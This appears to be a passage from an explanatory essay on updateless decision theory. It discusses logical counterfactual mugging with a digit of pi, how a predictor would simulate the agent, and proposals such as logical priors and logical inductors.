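Soto wrote the post in response to claims that superintelligent AI systems would avoid such conflicts simply by being updateless. Soto thinks this is unlikely, but also expects most thinking to be safe in practice, so the trade-off need not prevent anyone from acting. Still, someone who recommends acting from an early prior has to account for the harm of acting on its errors.

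### When the coin is a digit of pi

Choosing a prior is even harder when the information is mathematical. Nesov described a version of the mugging in which Omega uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. The digit is even, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on finding that it was even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit should think odd and even equally likely, so paying looks worth $4,950, even though anyone with a computer can check that the digit is 8.

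A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but the 10,000th digit of pi, which is even, could not have been odd. Any description of a world in which it is odd contains a contradiction, even if finding the contradiction takes a long calculation. So no such world exists among Lewis's possible worlds or in a multiverse that contains every mathematical structure. UDT evaluates a policy *π* by adding up *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, *π*) over possible worlds, and there is no world *w* to which it could assign the 0.5 probability of "odd".

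In a comment on the post about decision theory and metaphysics, Dai said that being updateless about empirical facts fits well with views on which the other possibilities exist, but that it is unclear what metaphysics would make sense of *logical updatelessness*. Logical updatelessness means choosing from a prior that leaves out mathematical facts the agent has since worked out. Someone who pays after tails because the heads world is as real as this one can't give the same reason for paying when the digit is even. A world where that digit is odd couldn't exist, and it isn't obvious how one could care about such a world.

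*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains why someone might want to pay anyway. Suppose an AI can't yet calculate a digit of pi, but must write a program that can and that will face Omega. For the AI, deciding whether the program should pay is like deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI treats ignorance of mathematics like any other ignorance, it will accept. This is the argument from self-modification again, but with the stranger conclusion that the program has to pay even if the digit's value is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post raises the question of whether the program should also accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

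A commenter on the post called this a type error, because mathematical statements belong to an agent's description of the world and a probability given to a statement isn't a degree of care about anything. This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the prior as a measure of concern, but it doesn't address the AI's reason for accepting the bet, which is only that it doesn't know the digit.

### What the predictor would have to do

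Omega also has trouble making its prediction. In the ordinary mugging, it can run the agent's program with the input "tails" and see whether the program pays. But suppose the digit is odd, and Omega runs the program, tells it that the digit is even and asks for $100. The program can check the digit and find that it is odd.

An agent could calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent works this out and pays, so Omega gives the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent works that out and keeps its $100. This rule never loses money, and its expected value before the calculation is $5,000, compared with $4,950 for always paying. But when the digit is odd, Omega's simulation shows only what the agent does when falsely told that the digit is even, not what it would do if the digit really were even.

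Nesov answered that Omega should alter the program so that the step that checks whether the digit is odd gives the opposite result. This is easy if the program has a single, clearly marked step for that check. But an agent might work out the digit in several ways, or in a way that is mixed up with the rest of its thinking. Soto points out that we have no principled way to identify which part of a computation calculates the digit. If Omega leaves some of it unchanged, the agent may notice conflicting results and conclude that it is in a simulation.

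One critic asked Nesov whether he would still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with the number 0 and asked what he would have done if 0 were odd. Nesov thought the principle was the same, but that imagining 0 as odd would mean changing many more beliefs, because so much else a person believes depends on 0 being even. The critic thought there was no objective answer to what Nesov would have done, so Omega's prediction would depend on Omega's design. In that case, an agent can't know whether paying is the better policy without knowing that design.

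Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considered comparing proofs instead. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses". Omega could use the shorter proof, which will probably follow the agent's own reasoning rather than calculate the digit and derive the result from the contradiction. But for some digits the calculation might be shorter than any proof about the agent. The agent could then lose the reward because of an arithmetic fact unrelated to its policy.

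### Treating the digit as a possible mistake

The metaphysics post offers a possible way to avoid impossible worlds. Nobody can check every step of a long calculation at once, so an agent that believes the digit is even might have miscalculated. Omega can then ask what the agent would do if it wrongly concluded that the digit was even. This question has an answer because the agent could really make that mistake.

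Dai had earlier suggested something related in reply to Nesov. If Omega makes its prediction by altering a copy's calculation, an agent that gets the answer "even" can't tell whether it is the original or the altered copy. It should give some probability to each, as in the argument from simulation, so even an updateful agent might pay.

Without an altered copy, the possibility of a mistake helps less. By the agent's updated beliefs, paying is worthwhile only if the probability of a mistake is more than 1/101. An agent that has checked the digit on two reliable computers can put the probability far below that. If it still pays, it must be using the probability of 0.5 it assigned before calculating. The possibility of a mistake gives it a coherent situation to think about, but no reason to give that situation half the weight. Another participant objected that what an agent does while malfunctioning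 is poor evidence of what it would do if the mathematics were different.

### Updating on mathematics alone

Another option is for an agent to ignore observations but use every mathematical fact it has worked out. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* thought this was the natural place to draw the line, because it never discourages an agent from thinking clearly and still allows cooperation in the cases that are likely to arise. The agent would do badly if muggings based on mathematics were common, but the commenter saw no reason to expect that.

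A more principled argument for it is that observations in UDT only locate the agent within a fixed collection of worlds, while working out a digit of pi corrects the agent's description of the whole collection. The calculation shows that some of the worlds the agent considered possible never were. A commenter on the earlier post argued along these lines that the agent should then re-evaluate its whole strategy, and tentatively concluded that it shouldn't pay.

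Soto cited the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that there is no sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths about the world, so different agents might draw the line in different places. The commenter replied that one can define the line for any particular agent by separating what it learns through its senses from what it calculates internally.

That makes the rule precise, but it can give odd results. An agent that works out the digit in its head will refuse to pay Omega. If it reads the same digit from a calculator's screen, it has made an observation, so it may have to pay until it repeats the calculation itself. One could count the calculator as part of the agent, but would then have to decide which other instruments count too.

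Soto's other worry was that some agents might gain an advantage by not using what they work out about others. In Chicken, a driver who deduces that the other will go straight has learned a mathematical fact about the other's program, and will swerve if they use it. Using such facts would be safe if everyone did, but Soto wasn't confident that everyone would. The commenter accepted that the rule would sometimes lose money, and preferred that to the complications of ignoring mathematics.

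### Acting from an early stage of mathematical belief

Someone who wants to pay in the pi case needs a prior from before the digit was calculated. Ordinary probability theory can't supply one, because it gives every consequence of the axioms the same certainty as the axioms. Participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the theory of AI alignment, looked for an alternative. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an agent that inherits its mathematical prior from creators who couldn't calculate the digit.

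This agent should pay Omega, but it should still do arithmetic when that helps. If someone offers it a straight bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, the agent should calculate the digit and accept only if it is odd. Given its creators' beliefs, this policy has an expected value of $5,000, compared with $4,950 for accepting without calculating.

The workshop first tried to build up theories by adding one axiom at a time, checking only that the result had no short proof of a contradiction. This could get stuck if adding a statement and adding its negation both led to short contradictions. The version that worked gives weights to several theories that may turn out to be inconsistent, such as arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". It then picks a theory at random and draws a random valid proof from it, with shorter proofs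 more likely. If *A* is the agent, *B* a program it could run and *U* the resulting utility, then

The probability that *U* = *u*, given that *A* runs *B*, is the probability that the proof shows "if *A* runs *B*, then *U* = *u*" divided by the probability that the proof shows "if *A* runs *B*, then *U* = some value".

The agent runs the program with the highest expected utility. Short proofs count for more, so a contradiction that takes a long calculation to find has little effect. Because the agent chooses a program and not just an answer, it can choose "calculate the digit, then decide" when it faces a straight bet. According to the notes, this gives the intended results with a suitable prior, so the choice of weights is still open.

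*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* proposes a substitute for logical updatelessness, in which the agent asks how well it would have done with a different strategy. But this assumes a reliable account of what would happen if a program did something it provably doesn't do. Omega lacked nearly the same thing when it tried to predict the agent.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs it briefly to choose a policy, which can then use the inductor's later results. In the pi case, the agent chooses its policy before the inductor has worked out the digit, so it chooses to pay. Demski says this approach handles several problems that seem to require logical updatelessness, but doubts that it offers the insight one would want from a real solution.

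It also leaves open how long "briefly" should be. If the early stage has worked out a hundred digits of pi, it will refuse to pay when Omega uses the twentieth decimal digit, which is 6, and agree when Omega uses the 10,000th. If it has worked out a million digits, it will refuse in both cases. If it has hardly begun, it may know too little to choose a sensible policy for anything.

In a separate note, Soto suggests letting the early stage, which advises the agent, keep learning, but much more slowly than the agent does. The agent might then pay Omega for a long time and stop once the early stage's advice changes. Soto thinks that problems this doesn't solve can't be solved, because no agent can both update and not update. But someone still has to decide how fast the early stage should learn, based on what they already believe.
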